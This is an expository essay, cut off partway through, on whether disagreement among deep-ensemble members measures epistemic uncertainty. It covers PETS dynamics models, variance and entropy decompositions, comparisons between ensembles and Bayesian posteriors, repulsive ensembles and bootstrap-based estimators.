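# Whether disagreement in deep ensembles measures epistemic uncertainty

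## What ensemble disagreement is and what it is supposed to measure

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks, called members, that have the same architecture and are trained separately on the same task. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the members' predictions. The older reason for building ensembles is that averaging tends to improve accuracy. The newer reason is to use the spread of the members' predictions as a sign of uncertainty. Practitioners treat a prediction as well supported by the data when the members nearly agree, and as closer to a guess when they disagree.

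The standard claim is that disagreement among the members of an ensemble measures epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance of the true relation between input and output. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness in an outcome that remains even for someone who knows that relation. A wheeled robot that has only ever driven on carpet faces both kinds. Its wheels slip a little at random, and no knowledge of carpet would predict each slip, so that uncertainty is aleatoric. The uncertainty about how it would move on tile is epistemic, because its motion there may be very regular, but the robot's data doesn't determine what that motion would be.

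The claim is important for learned dynamics models, which are networks that predict the next state of an environment from its current state and an action. A planner repeatedly feeds such a model its own predictions, so small errors compound, and the planner needs a way to detect when the predictions are no longer reliable.

### Training the members

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed ensembles as an alternative to Bayesian neural networks, which learn a probability distribution over weights and cost much more to train. For a numerical target, each member has two outputs at an input $x$, a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$. Training minimizes the negative log-likelihood of the observed values under that Gaussian, which for one data point is, up to a constant,

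$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2(x) + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}.$$

A larger variance shrinks the second term and raises the first. For a fixed mean, the loss is lowest when the variance equals the average squared error at that input. So each member learns its own estimate of the noise, with no separate labels for it. (In classification the members output class probabilities instead, and the ensemble averages them.)

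A deep ensemble has five members by default, and each one trains on the whole dataset. The members differ in their seed, the number that determines the random choices in a training run. These are mainly the starting values of the weights (initialization) and the order in which training visits the examples (data order).

The bootstrap adds another source of difference between members. Each member gets its own sample of $N$ points, drawn with replacement from a dataset of $N$ points, so some points appear several times and others not at all. A given point appears at least once with probability $1-(1-1/N)^N$, which approaches $1-e^{-1}\approx 0.632$ as $N$ grows. With 10,000 recorded transitions, each member would train on about 6,320 distinct ones. Resampling stands in for collecting a fresh dataset for every member, but it leaves each member without over a third of the data.

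### An ensemble as a dynamics model

PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling) applies this design to control. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) used five members, each trained on its own bootstrap sample. Each member takes the current state and action and outputs a Gaussian over the next state.

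PETS evaluates a candidate sequence of actions by simulating it from 20 copies of the current state, called particles. At each step up to the planning horizon, it draws each particle's next state from the Gaussian predicted by one ensemble member. The planner averages the reward over the particles, picks the best sequence it has found, executes only the first action and then plans again.

In one variant, each particle keeps the same ensemble member for the whole rollout. Chua and colleagues justify this by noting that the true dynamics do not change between steps, so a candidate for them should not either. Keeping the member fixed also makes it possible to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. The aleatoric part is the variance among particles that share a member, averaged over members, and the epistemic part is the variance between the members' average particles.

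In the 2018 results, PETS needed 8 times fewer samples on a simulated running task called half-cheetah than Soft Actor-Critic and 125 times fewer than Proximal Policy Optimization, two methods that learn to act without a dynamics model. The comparison of components gives weaker support for the value of disagreement. Chua and colleagues ranked ensembles of Gaussian-output networks highest for final performance, but a single Gaussian-output network, which has no disagreement, ranked above an ensemble of networks that output only point predictions.

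Good control therefore does not show what the spread measures. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position* that current estimators of epistemic uncertainty are incomplete, and they make the general point that a method can do well on a downstream task through mechanisms unrelated to epistemic uncertainty.

### Splitting the total in two

With $M$ members, the ensemble's prediction is an equal mixture of $M$ Gaussians. Writing $\bar\mu$ for the average of the means, the variance of the mixture splits exactly:

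$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{total}} = \text{aleatoric term} + \text{epistemic term}.$$

The aleatoric term is the average of the variances that the members predict, and the epistemic term is the variance of their means.

Suppose five members predict that the robot will move 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.1 and 0.9 metres, each with a predicted variance of 0.04. The mean prediction is 1.0, and the squared deviations from it are 0, 0.04, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01. The epistemic term is the average of these, 0.02. The aleatoric term is 0.04, so the total is 0.06. If all five members had predicted exactly 1.0 with variance 0.06, the total would be the same but the epistemic term would be zero.

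Five members is a small sample for estimating a variance. If their means are distributed like draws from a Gaussian, the standard error of the estimate is about 70% of the true variance. The difference between an epistemic term of 0.02 at one input and 0.03 at another may therefore be due only to which seeds went into the ensemble.

For class labels the usual tool is Shannon entropy $H$, which is largest when all classes are equally likely and zero when one class is certain. The epistemic term becomes the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions:

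$$I = H\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m\right) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m).$$

This is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member. In active learning, where an algorithm chooses which examples to have labelled, it is called BALD. In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) applied a split into aleatoric and epistemic parts to active learning and to reinforcement learning with a learned model.

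Suppose one ensemble member assigns probability 0.9 to the first of two classes and another assigns 0.1. Their average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.693 nats (the unit for entropy computed with natural logarithms). Each member's own entropy is 0.325 nats, so the epistemic term is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats, reflecting the conflict between two confident predictions. If both members had assigned 0.5, the average would be the same, but the epistemic term would be zero because their predictions would not differ.

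### Where epistemic uncertainty comes from

Both formulas are exact statements about the ensemble. Whether the term with the "epistemic" label captures ignorance of the world depends on where the ignorance comes from. Jiménez and colleagues sort the sources as follows, though they divide bias further in two:

- Data uncertainty: another training set from the same source would have given a different prediction.
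- Procedural uncertainty: another seed would have given a different prediction from the same data.
- Bias: the prediction is off even on average over training sets and seeds, because the network cannot represent the truth or because regularization and limited data pull training away from it.
- Distribution shift: the conditions of use differ from those that produced the training data.

Data and procedural uncertainty are both variances, and they add up. If $D$ is the training set, $\gamma$ the seed and $\hat y$ the prediction, then

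$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat y) = \mathbb{E}_D[\mathrm{Var}_\gamma(\hat y)] + \mathrm{Var}_D(\mathbb{E}_\gamma[\hat y]).$$

The left-hand term of the sum comes from the training procedure and the right-hand term comes from the data. When ensemble members differ only by seed, they all train on the same $D$, so their spread does not directly estimate the data term. Bootstrapping varies $D$ artificially by resampling it.

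The spread of an ensemble's predictions does not reflect a bias that all members share, however many members there are. The shared error can also be counted as aleatoric uncertainty. Each member fits its variance to its squared error in training, so a systematic error in the mean raises the predicted variance just as noise would. Jiménez and colleagues show this on a one-dimensional problem where, on one side of the input range, the function oscillates rapidly and the data have almost no noise. Their deep ensemble failed to follow the oscillations there and reported high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty, the reverse of the truth.

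Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the entropy split a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as aleatoric or epistemic depending on the model class and the input features. Suppose the robot drives on both carpet and tile but its state vector does not record which. The difference between floors is then irreducible scatter, but the model could learn it if the robot had a floor sensor. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, likewise concluded that a change of context can turn aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic and back.

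### Rival definitions of "epistemic"

Even with the inputs and the model class fixed, researchers use the word for at least three different quantities.

Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as uncertainty that more data can reduce. Kendall and Gal wrote in 2017 that it "can be explained away given enough data", and surveys have repeated the idea since. The definition has to specify which data, because more data from driving on carpet may not reduce uncertainty about driving on tile at all. Hüllermeier and Waegeman do this by holding the learning problem fixed, including the input distribution, while the number of observations grows.

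The mutual-information definition takes the true function to be unknown and measures how much, on average, seeing the outcome at an input would reduce an observer's uncertainty about that function. It does not refer to future training data. The formula for class labels above is this quantity computed with the ensemble's members as the candidate functions. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that no classification of uncertainty can satisfy both this definition and the reducibility definition in every case.

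*DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) defines epistemic uncertainty at an input as excess error, which is the predictor's expected loss minus the lowest expected loss that any predictor could reach there. Under squared error, this is $(f(x)-\mu^*(x))^2$, where $f$ is the prediction and $\mu^*$ the true mean. Under log loss, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true label distribution to the predicted one, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Lahlou and colleagues prefer excess error to any measure based on spread because it includes bias.

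The worked example shows how much the epistemic term can differ from the ensemble's excess squared error. The five members' predictions average 1.0, and the epistemic term is 0.02. If the true mean is 1.3, the excess error is 0.09, more than four times the epistemic term. If the true mean is 1.0, the excess error is zero, but the epistemic term is still 0.02.

If the truth behaves like one more draw from the distribution that produced the members, each member is as good a candidate for the true function as any other, and disagreement equals the expected error of the average prediction. For squared error, the expectation over those candidates is the variance of the members' means. Similarly, for labels, if the true probability is 0.9 or 0.1, the averaged prediction of 0.5 has an excess log loss of 0.368 nats, which is exactly the mutual information. Most of the dispute over deep ensembles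 is about whether anything like this condition holds for networks that differ by a random seed or a resample of the training data.

Even a proper Bayesian calculation can give a poor estimate of how much uncertainty more data would remove. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, treat the mutual-information score as an estimate of how much the model's predictive entropy would fall with unlimited data. They tested it in very simple models with exact inference, so that neither misspecification nor the training procedure could cause errors. With few observations the estimate could be far off, because a model that has seen little data simulates future data badly. The score was closer to the information that the next single observation would give about the parameters.

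That result helps to explain why, in the active-learning experiments that Bickford Smith and colleagues examined, choosing examples by mutual information gave better models even though plain predictive entropy was often the better estimator of the long-run reduction. A score can be useful for deciding what to label next without accurately measuring the quantity it is named after.

### Four tests of "measures"

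"Measures", like "epistemic", can mean several things. Ensemble disagreement can measure epistemic uncertainty in one sense but not in another, so it helps to separate four tests.

The most lenient standard is ranking, which requires that inputs with higher disagreement have greater expected excess error. An ensemble whose epistemic term is always a tenth of the excess squared error meets this standard perfectly, because only the order of the inputs matters. Ranking is enough for choosing which states to explore or which predictions to send to a person for review.

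Getting the scale right is a stricter requirement, because an epistemic term of 0.02 has to go with an expected excess squared error of about 0.02. This matters when a planner weighs disagreement against reward, or adds the epistemic and aleatoric variances to form an interval. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues relied on calibration, which compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies. But calibration concerns the *total* uncertainty, so an overestimated aleatoric term can offset an underestimated epistemic one. A more direct check on the variance part, though it still leaves out bias, is to train many networks across fresh datasets as well as fresh seeds, and compare their full spread with the ensemble's. Jiménez and colleagues do this with simulated data, where fresh datasets are easy to generate.

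Most users expect disagreement to grow where data are missing, so the robot's five members should disagree more about tile than about carpet. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues made higher uncertainty on inputs from an unfamiliar dataset one of their two criteria of quality, and Chua and colleagues say that disagreement far from the data captures epistemic uncertainty in PETS. An ensemble could rank familiar carpet states correctly and still agree, wrongly, about tile, so growth and ranking are separate properties. Predictions far from the data also aren't always wrong. If the true relation is a straight line and the members have learned it, they can be right a long way out, and a rise in disagreement there would be a false alarm.

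The last test is whether disagreement declines as data are added. Chua and colleagues state that epistemic uncertainty should vanish in the limit of infinite data, and Young notes that papers often validate an estimator by showing that it shrinks as the dataset grows. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because members can converge on the same wrong function, in which case disagreement goes to zero while the error stays the same. Differences between seeds can also persist however much data there is. So the decline in disagreement has to match the decline in excess error, and it has to happen at the inputs that the new data bear on.

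## The case that ensemble members sample the posterior

A Bayesian posterior weights each candidate function by its prior probability (how plausible it was before the data) and by how well it fits the data. If the prior was right, the true function behaves like another draw from the posterior. So if training runs with different seeds were also draws from the posterior, or close to it, the spread of their predictions would match the size of the epistemic uncertainty as well as correctly rank inputs by it.

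Ensemble members are arguably close to posterior samples. A large network has far more weights than its data can determine, so many different functions fit the training data about equally well, and each training run ends at one of them. These functions agree where the data settle the answer and differ elsewhere, so their spread shows what the data leave open. The robot's five members all fit the carpet data, but their predictions for tile differ.

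Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, offered this as the solution to a puzzle. Ensembles that varied nothing except the seed kept outperforming approximate Bayesian networks, above all when the test data had shifted. Their hypothesis was that separate runs reach different modes, meaning distinct functions that fit the data well, while the popular Bayesian approximations describe the surroundings of a single mode. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, went further and argued that a deep ensemble already performs approximate Bayesian averaging. The quantity it approximates is

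$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw,$$

in which every setting $w$ of the weights contributes its prediction in proportion to its posterior probability. Ordinary training replaces the integral with one setting, and an ensemble replaces it with $M$ settings that count equally. Wilson and Izmailov expect the gain to be large because predictions change little within one region of good weights and a lot between regions. A tenth sample from the same region is then nearly redundant.

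Wilson and Izmailov also expect a deep ensemble's members to converge as data arrive and the posterior concentrates, because the ensemble retrains one architecture. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) makes the same prediction. Such convergence would fit Bayesian averaging, which assumes that one hypothesis is correct and averages only because the data cannot yet single it out. Some other ensembles combine their members to build a richer model than any one of them, and those members can stay different however much data arrive.

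### The loss landscape

The evidence for separate modes comes from the loss landscape, which is the training loss as a function of the weights. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood plus the negative logarithm of a Gaussian prior, which penalizes large weights, its minima are the peaks of the posterior density.

Fort and colleagues found that the weight vectors of two independently trained networks have a cosine similarity close to zero. This is weak evidence of anything, because two random vectors in $d$ dimensions have a cosine similarity of typical size $1/\sqrt d$, about 0.001 for a million weights. Reordering a layer's hidden neurons, along with their connections, also changes the weight vector without changing the function. This is why Fort and colleagues define a mode by its function rather than its location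 in weight space.

The loss is high in the middle of the straight line between two trained networks, so averaging their weights gives a bad network. But in 2018 Garipov, Draxler and their colleagues showed in separate papers that curved paths of low loss join such pairs, a property called mode connectivity. Fort and colleagues built a path of this kind by starting from points on the straight line and minimizing the training loss from each. Accuracy stayed fairly constant along the path, but the predicted labels changed. The path therefore connects different functions that fit the data about equally well, as one would expect if the data don't determine a single function.

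Earlier work had found paths of low loss between trained networks. Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, found volumes of low loss. They took two trained VGG-16 networks (a standard image classifier) and added connecting points one at a time, training each so that the region spanned by all the points kept a low loss. The region's volume did not collapse until they added the eleventh point, so the set of good solutions has at least ten dimensions there. Networks sampled from these regions classified more than 98% of the training images correctly.

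This supports the premise that many functions fit the data. The good solutions look more like one connected continuum than a set of isolated peaks, so the word "mode" is slightly misleading. An ensemble of five contains only five points from that continuum.

### How different the functions are

Fort and colleagues trained three convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10, a set of small images with 50,000 training examples in ten classes, and reached test accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%. They repeated some of the experiments on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and on the much larger ImageNet.

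Fort and colleagues compared independent training runs with functions sampled around a single run. They sampled these functions by moving away from a trained solution in random directions, switching off random units (dropout), or drawing weights from a Gaussian fitted to the weights from late in training. One version of the Gaussian treated every weight separately, and another kept the main correlations between weights. These samples represent Bayesian approximations that stay near one solution.

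Inaccurate networks disagree with others more often because they make more errors, so raw disagreement would make them look more diverse. Fort and colleagues therefore divided the share of differing labels by the error rate and plotted the result against accuracy. Independently trained networks were more diverse at a given accuracy than networks from any of the sampling methods, and the gap widened on harder datasets and with stronger networks. Initialization contributed more to this diversity than data order did.

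They then tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 on images from SVHN, a set of house-number photographs that belong to none of CIFAR-10's ten classes. With five functions per method, they computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence $\sum_m \mathrm{KL}(p_m\,\|\,\bar p)$, where $\bar p$ is the average of the predictions $p_m$ and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Defined this way, the Jensen–Shannon divergence equals the number of members times the mutual information between label and member.

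| Source of the functions | Divergence on SVHN |
|---|---|
| Independent runs | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
| Checkpoints within one run | 0.153 |
| Gaussian with the main correlations | 0.087 |
| Gaussian with each weight separate | 0.034 |

Independent runs differ 2.5 times as much as checkpoints of one run and 11 times as much as samples from the simplest Gaussian. So methods that stay near one solution miss a lot of variation that the training data allow. But the table has no row for the true posterior, so it doesn't show whether 0.384 is too high, too low or about right.

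The same problem affects a comparison that Fort and colleagues count in favour of ensembles. They ran a cyclic Monte Carlo sampler, which repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate to visit several modes, and found that independently trained networks were significantly more diverse than the ones it sampled. Since the sampler is designed to sample the posterior, either it explored too little or the ensemble spread too widely, and measuring diversity alone can't show which.

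The members are also not fully independent. If two CIFAR-10 classifiers with 90% accuracy made their mistakes independently, they would give different labels to about 19% of images. In the experiments, separately trained networks disagreed less often than they would have if their errors were independent. The members therefore share some errors, which the spread of their predictions does not capture.

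Later work confirmed that networks can match on familiar data and differ elsewhere. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained five DenseNet121 networks on ImageNet with different seeds, and all had accuracies between 74.25% and 74.46%. But independently trained networks had very different losses on unfamiliar images. Across five seeds, one method of detecting such images mistook between 46.58% and 84.70% of them for familiar ones.

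### Different functions are not yet posterior samples

All of this shows that ensemble members differ where the data permit it. That isn't enough to show that they sample the posterior, because a posterior also assigns a weight to each function.

Suppose two kinds of function fit the robot's carpet data. One kind predicts a move of 1.0 metre on tile and has 90% of the posterior probability, and the other predicts 2.0 metres and has 10%. The posterior variance of the prediction is $0.9\times0.1\times1^2=0.09$. If training ends at each kind half the time, a large ensemble has a variance of 0.25, almost three times the posterior variance, and a mean of 1.5 metres instead of 1.1. The members disagree because the carpet data don't determine how far the robot moves on tile, but the size of the disagreement depends on how often training ends at each kind of function.

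Those habits have no evident reason to match the posterior. Under plain gradient descent, a minimum turns up as often as the random starting point falls in its basin of attraction, the set of starting points that lead to it. The posterior mass around the same minimum depends on how low and how wide it is. If the posterior is roughly Gaussian there, the mass is proportional to

$$\frac{e^{-L(\hat w)}}{\sqrt{\det A}},$$

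where $L$ is the regularized loss, $\hat w$ the minimum and $A$ the matrix of second derivatives of $L$ at that point. A basin can be wide at the rim and narrow at the bottom, in which case training visits it far more often than the posterior would.

According to *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice* (2025), the approximation is good when the peaks of the posterior are sharp and equally high. When they aren't, several runs may reach the same peak, or the peaks may need very different weights. Each run also yields only the function at the top of its peak, omitting neighbouring functions that fit almost as well.

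The last of these failures is total in simple models. If we estimate a constant from $N$ noisy measurements with noise variance $\sigma^2$ and a flat prior, the posterior variance is $\sigma^2/N$. But squared error has a single minimum, the average of the measurements, so every ensemble member trained on the full data ends there regardless of its seed. Their disagreement is therefore zero for any $N$. Neural networks avoid this only because their loss has many points where training can stop.

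Wilson and Izmailov reply that they never needed the members to be random draws. They aim to compute the integral, for which "we do not need samples from a posterior". They are right about numerical integration, where well-chosen points often give more accurate results than random ones. However, integration rules with chosen points normally weight each point by the volume it represents, while a deep ensemble weights every member equally. On their account, the ensemble is an approximation of unknown quality, which someone then has to check against a trusted posterior.

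Another argument changes the prior. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) interprets ensembles as exact Bayesian averaging under a prior that is learned from the data and consists of point masses at the members. Equal weights are then correct when the members fit equally well. This makes the ensemble Bayesian, but the prior is hard to justify. Few people would say before collecting any data that the truth must be one of five particular functions, and training with different seeds would produce a different prior.

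### Ensembles against long-run sampling

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is the most trusted reference for a network's posterior. It moves through weight space like a ball rolling over a landscape with repeated random pushes. If it runs long enough, it samples weights in proportion to their posterior probability. HMC takes too much computation for ordinary use, so researchers have compared ensembles with it mostly on small problems.

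Wilson and Izmailov compared a deep ensemble with a nearly exact posterior, which they obtained by combining 200 HMC chains on a one-dimensional regression problem. An ensemble of 50 networks came close to this posterior, even in the gaps between clusters of data, where the true posterior is wide. The ensemble approached it quickly as they added networks. Variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior, was badly overconfident in the gaps and did not improve with more samples.

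D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, ran a very similar test and got the opposite result. Their plain ensemble was far too confident between two clusters of data, where HMC's predictions were uncertain. In a two-dimensional classification problem, the members seemed to collapse onto the same classifier, and the ensemble's predictions were uncertain only near the decision boundary and the origin. On a third toy problem, from the tutorial *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), the ensemble reproduced the general shape of the uncertainty obtained by sampling, but its means and standard deviations clearly differed.

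These results are hard to reconcile with the general claim that ensembles approximate the posterior. The accuracy of an ensemble's spread in a gap in the training data seems to depend on whether the dataset and network happen to let training end at enough different solutions.

For modern image networks, the main evidence is *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), which reports HMC runs that used the full dataset at every step and ran on hundreds of specialized chips. The ensembles' predictive distributions differed from HMC's, but they were about as close to it as those of a standard low-compute sampler that adds noise to gradient descent, and closer than those of standard variational inference. The HMC networks detected unfamiliar inputs well but generalized surprisingly badly under domain shift. So an ensemble that departs from the posterior need not perform worse,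 but the departure is evidence against treating the ensemble's spread as the posterior's.

If the main defect of ensembles were the missing width around each solution, modeling that width should help. Wilson and Izmailov's method, which fits a Gaussian around every member and samples from all of them, clearly beat plain ensembles on heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images. More recently, however, *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) reported that large plain ensembles match or beat ensembles of Bayesian networks on data that resemble the training data. In their 2026 survey of the field, Gillis and Trappenberg still credit methods that reach several modes with the strongest uncertainty estimates, but they note that low-compute approximations often differ substantially from HMC.

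### Making the members repel each other

D'Angelo and Fortuin's remedy follows from asking what plain training leaves out. Let $q$ be the distribution of the members' weights. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid D)\big)=\mathbb E_{q}\big[-\log p(w\mid D)\big]-H(q),$$

where $H(q)$ is the entropy of $q$, here an integral over the weights. Plain training pushes each member uphill on $\log p(w\mid D)$, which lowers the expectation and ignores the entropy. Since only the entropy rewards $q$ for staying spread out, the members slide to the tops of the peaks.

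Descending on the whole expression gives each member the velocity $\nabla\log p(w\mid D)-\nabla\log q(w)$. The two gradients cancel when $q$ equals the posterior, so the distribution then stops changing. Nobody has a formula for $q$, but the members themselves provide an estimate of it. With a kernel $k$ that is large for nearby weight vectors, such as $\exp(-\lVert w_i-w_j\rVert^2/h)$, and a step size $\epsilon$, the update becomes

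$$w_i\leftarrow w_i+\epsilon\left(\nabla_{w_i}\log p(w_i\mid D)-\frac{\sum_j\nabla_{w_i}k(w_i,w_j)}{\sum_j k(w_i,w_j)}\right).$$

The gradient of the kernel points towards neighbouring members, so subtracting it pushes member $i$ away from them. D'Angelo and Fortuin show that the ensemble converges to the true posterior as the number of members goes to infinity and the estimate of $q$ becomes exact. With five members in a space of a million dimensions, the estimate is bound to be crude, so this result gives little assurance that those members sample the posterior.

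Repulsion between weights has another weakness, because two members can have different weights but compute the same function with its neurons in a different order. In the toy regression, the weight-space version failed between the clusters, as the plain ensemble had. D'Angelo and Fortuin therefore also applied the kernel to the members' predictions on a batch of training inputs. This version came very close to HMC in the regression, and its uncertainty was suitably high away from the data in the classification problem.

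On real images the gains were small, and some other measures got worse. D'Angelo and Fortuin scored detection of unfamiliar images by AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN, one function-space method raised the AUROC of disagreement from 0.736 to 0.758, but lowered the AUROC of predictive entropy from 0.843 to 0.791 and accuracy from 85.6% to 84.9%. On FashionMNIST, an easier set of clothing images, both AUROCs improved slightly.

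Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, treat both ensembles and variational methods as gradient flows in the space of probability distributions over the weights. The loss is not convex in the weights, so training can stop in many places. But the average loss under a distribution $q$ over the weights is linear in $q$, and adding a convex penalty for departing from the prior makes the problem convex in $q$. Wild and colleagues propose a family of interacting ensembles and prove that it converges to a well-defined global minimizer.

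The proof covers members that interact through the penalty. Without the penalty, where a member finishes still depends on where it started, so the weighting problem remains. Other methods train the members separately. Anchored ensembles pull each member towards its own random draw from the prior. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) states assumptions under which a conventional ensemble is approximately Bayesian, and adjusts the ensemble's results after training.

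### Uncertain weights and a known function

A plain ensemble provably gets the weighting right in one case. Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. If the network has exactly as many hidden neurons as the true function needs, then with unlimited data the posterior concentrates on the true weights and all their reorderings. Five neurons have 120 orderings, all equally probable by symmetry. Rügamer notes that the limiting distribution of a deep ensemble has the same form.

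All 120 settings compute the same function, so the posterior and the ensemble both have zero predictive disagreement. This makes the match between them less reassuring, because there is no epistemic uncertainty about the function left to measure.

When a network has more neurons than necessary, the ensemble's distribution over weights differs from the posterior. One true neuron can split into two copies that contribute fractions $c$ and $1-c$ of the original output. The first copy's incoming and outgoing weights are both multiplied by $\sqrt c$, and the second's by $\sqrt{1-c}$. The sum of squared weights doesn't change, so the penalty on large weights is the same for every split. The posterior over $c$ therefore stays spread out even with unlimited data, and a deep ensemble does not fully represent it.

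This doesn't affect predictions, since every split gives the same output. But it shows that uncertainty about weights is the wrong thing for ensemble disagreement to measure. In Rügamer's simulations with a network of the right size, predictive variance vanished as the amount of data grew, while the variance of the weights stayed constant.

The simulations also included datasets as small as 64 examples. In networks of the right size, plain ensembles gave similar predictive uncertainty to posterior sampling initialized at the ensemble's members, except when data were scarce. Sampling did better with scarce data because it also captured the uncertainty that comes from having few examples. A robot that has just started to learn its own dynamics has similarly little data.

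## The case that seed variation is most of the bootstrap uncertainty

Estimating epistemic uncertainty with the bootstrap takes less computation than sampling the posterior, because it needs only ordinary training on resampled data. *Frequentist Validity of Epistemic Uncertainty Estimators* (Jain and Bates, 2025) uses the bootstrap to defend deep ensembles. It proves that, with enough data, a bootstrap estimate of epistemic uncertainty matches the Bayesian one. It also finds that in neural networks most of the bootstrap estimate comes from variation between random seeds, which is what a deep ensemble measures. If both claims held for the same networks, a deep ensemble would capture most of the Bayesian epistemic uncertainty without a prior or any resampling.

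### From the posterior to the bootstrap

For class labels, the epistemic term is the mutual information $I$, the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy. When the candidate predictions lie close together, a Taylor expansion of the entropy around their average turns this into a sum of variances:

$$I \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_k)}{\bar p_k},$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ and $\bar p_k$ its average. For two classes the sum becomes $\mathrm{Var}(p)/\big(2\bar p(1-\bar p)\big)$. It works tolerably even for a wide spread. Two members that predict 0.9 and 0.1 have a variance of 0.16, which gives 0.32 nats against the exact 0.368.

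The next step is to find the posterior variance. Under suitable assumptions, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem implies that the posterior narrows to a Gaussian around the true parameters as data accumulate. Its covariance is the inverse of the Fisher information divided by the number of observations $N$. The Fisher information describes how sharply the likelihood of one observation changes with the parameters, so its inverse is large in directions that the data barely constrain. Combining this with the expansion, Jain and Bates obtain

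$$I = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_k \frac{\sigma_k^2}{p_k} + \text{a remainder that shrinks faster than } 1/N.$$

Here $p_k$ is the true probability of class $k$, and $\sigma_k^2/N$ is the posterior variance of the predicted probability. The variance depends on the inverse Fisher information and on how sensitive the prediction is to each parameter.

According to this formula, doubling the data roughly halves the epistemic uncertainty. The same spread also gives a higher epistemic uncertainty when the outcome is nearly certain. With two classes and a standard deviation of 0.03, the mutual information is about 0.0018 nats if the true probability is 0.5 and 0.0095 nats if it is 0.95. Jain and Bates find this reasonable because more data could do a lot to correct scattered predictions of a nearly certain outcome.

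Their bootstrap estimator applies the mutual-information formula to networks trained on resampled data, as if those networks were posterior samples. They resample by giving every training example a random positive weight from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, rather than by drawing examples with replacement. They expect networks to train better when no example drops out entirely, but the theorem holds for both versions. In large samples, the best-fitting parameters vary across the resampled datasets with the same covariance as the posterior, so the ratio of the Bayesian mutual information to the bootstrap estimate converges to one.

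In a logistic regression with two parameters, 100 bootstrap fits and 100 posterior samples gave nearly the same curve of epistemic uncertainty.

### Splitting the estimate

A network's prediction depends on the resampled dataset $D^*$ and on the seed $\gamma$. Let $p(D^*,\gamma)$ be that prediction and $\bar p(D^*)$ its average over seeds with the dataset fixed. The bootstrap estimate is the entropy of the overall average minus the average entropy of the single networks. Subtracting the average entropy of $\bar p(D^*)$ and adding it back splits the estimate in two:

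$$I_b=\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb E_{D^*}[\bar p(D^*)]\big)-\mathbb E_{D^*}\big[H(\bar p(D^*))\big]}_{\text{resampling term}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_{D^*}\Big[H(\bar p(D^*))-\mathbb E_\gamma[H(p(D^*,\gamma))]\Big]}_{\text{seed term}}.$$

The resampling term is the disagreement between ensembles trained on different versions of the data, where each ensemble has enough members to average out the effect of the seeds. The seed term is the disagreement within each ensemble, averaged over the versions. Neither term can be negative, because entropy is concave.

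Suppose two seeds give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 on one resampled dataset, and 0.7 and 0.3 on another. The averages over seeds are 0.7 and 0.5. The resampling term is 0.021 nats, the seed term is 0.092, and the full estimate is 0.113.

A deep ensemble trains all its members on the original data $D$, so its mutual information is

$$I_{\text{ens}}=H(\bar p(D))-\mathbb E_\gamma[H(p(D,\gamma))].$$

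This is the expression inside the seed term, with the original data instead of resampled data. The split is the entropy counterpart of the variance decomposition that Jiménez and colleagues use for regression.

### Four classification tasks

Jain and Bates estimated the terms by training one ensemble on the full data and others on resampled versions of it. Each ensemble had ten members, or four for ImageNet. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they trained ResNet-18 image classifiers from random starting weights, shrinking the ImageNet images to 32 × 32 pixels. For ISIC, a collection of skin-lesion images, they trained a small two-layer network on features from a pretrained ResNet-50. For AG News, which sorts news articles into four topics, they fine-tuned TinyBERT, a small pretrained language model.

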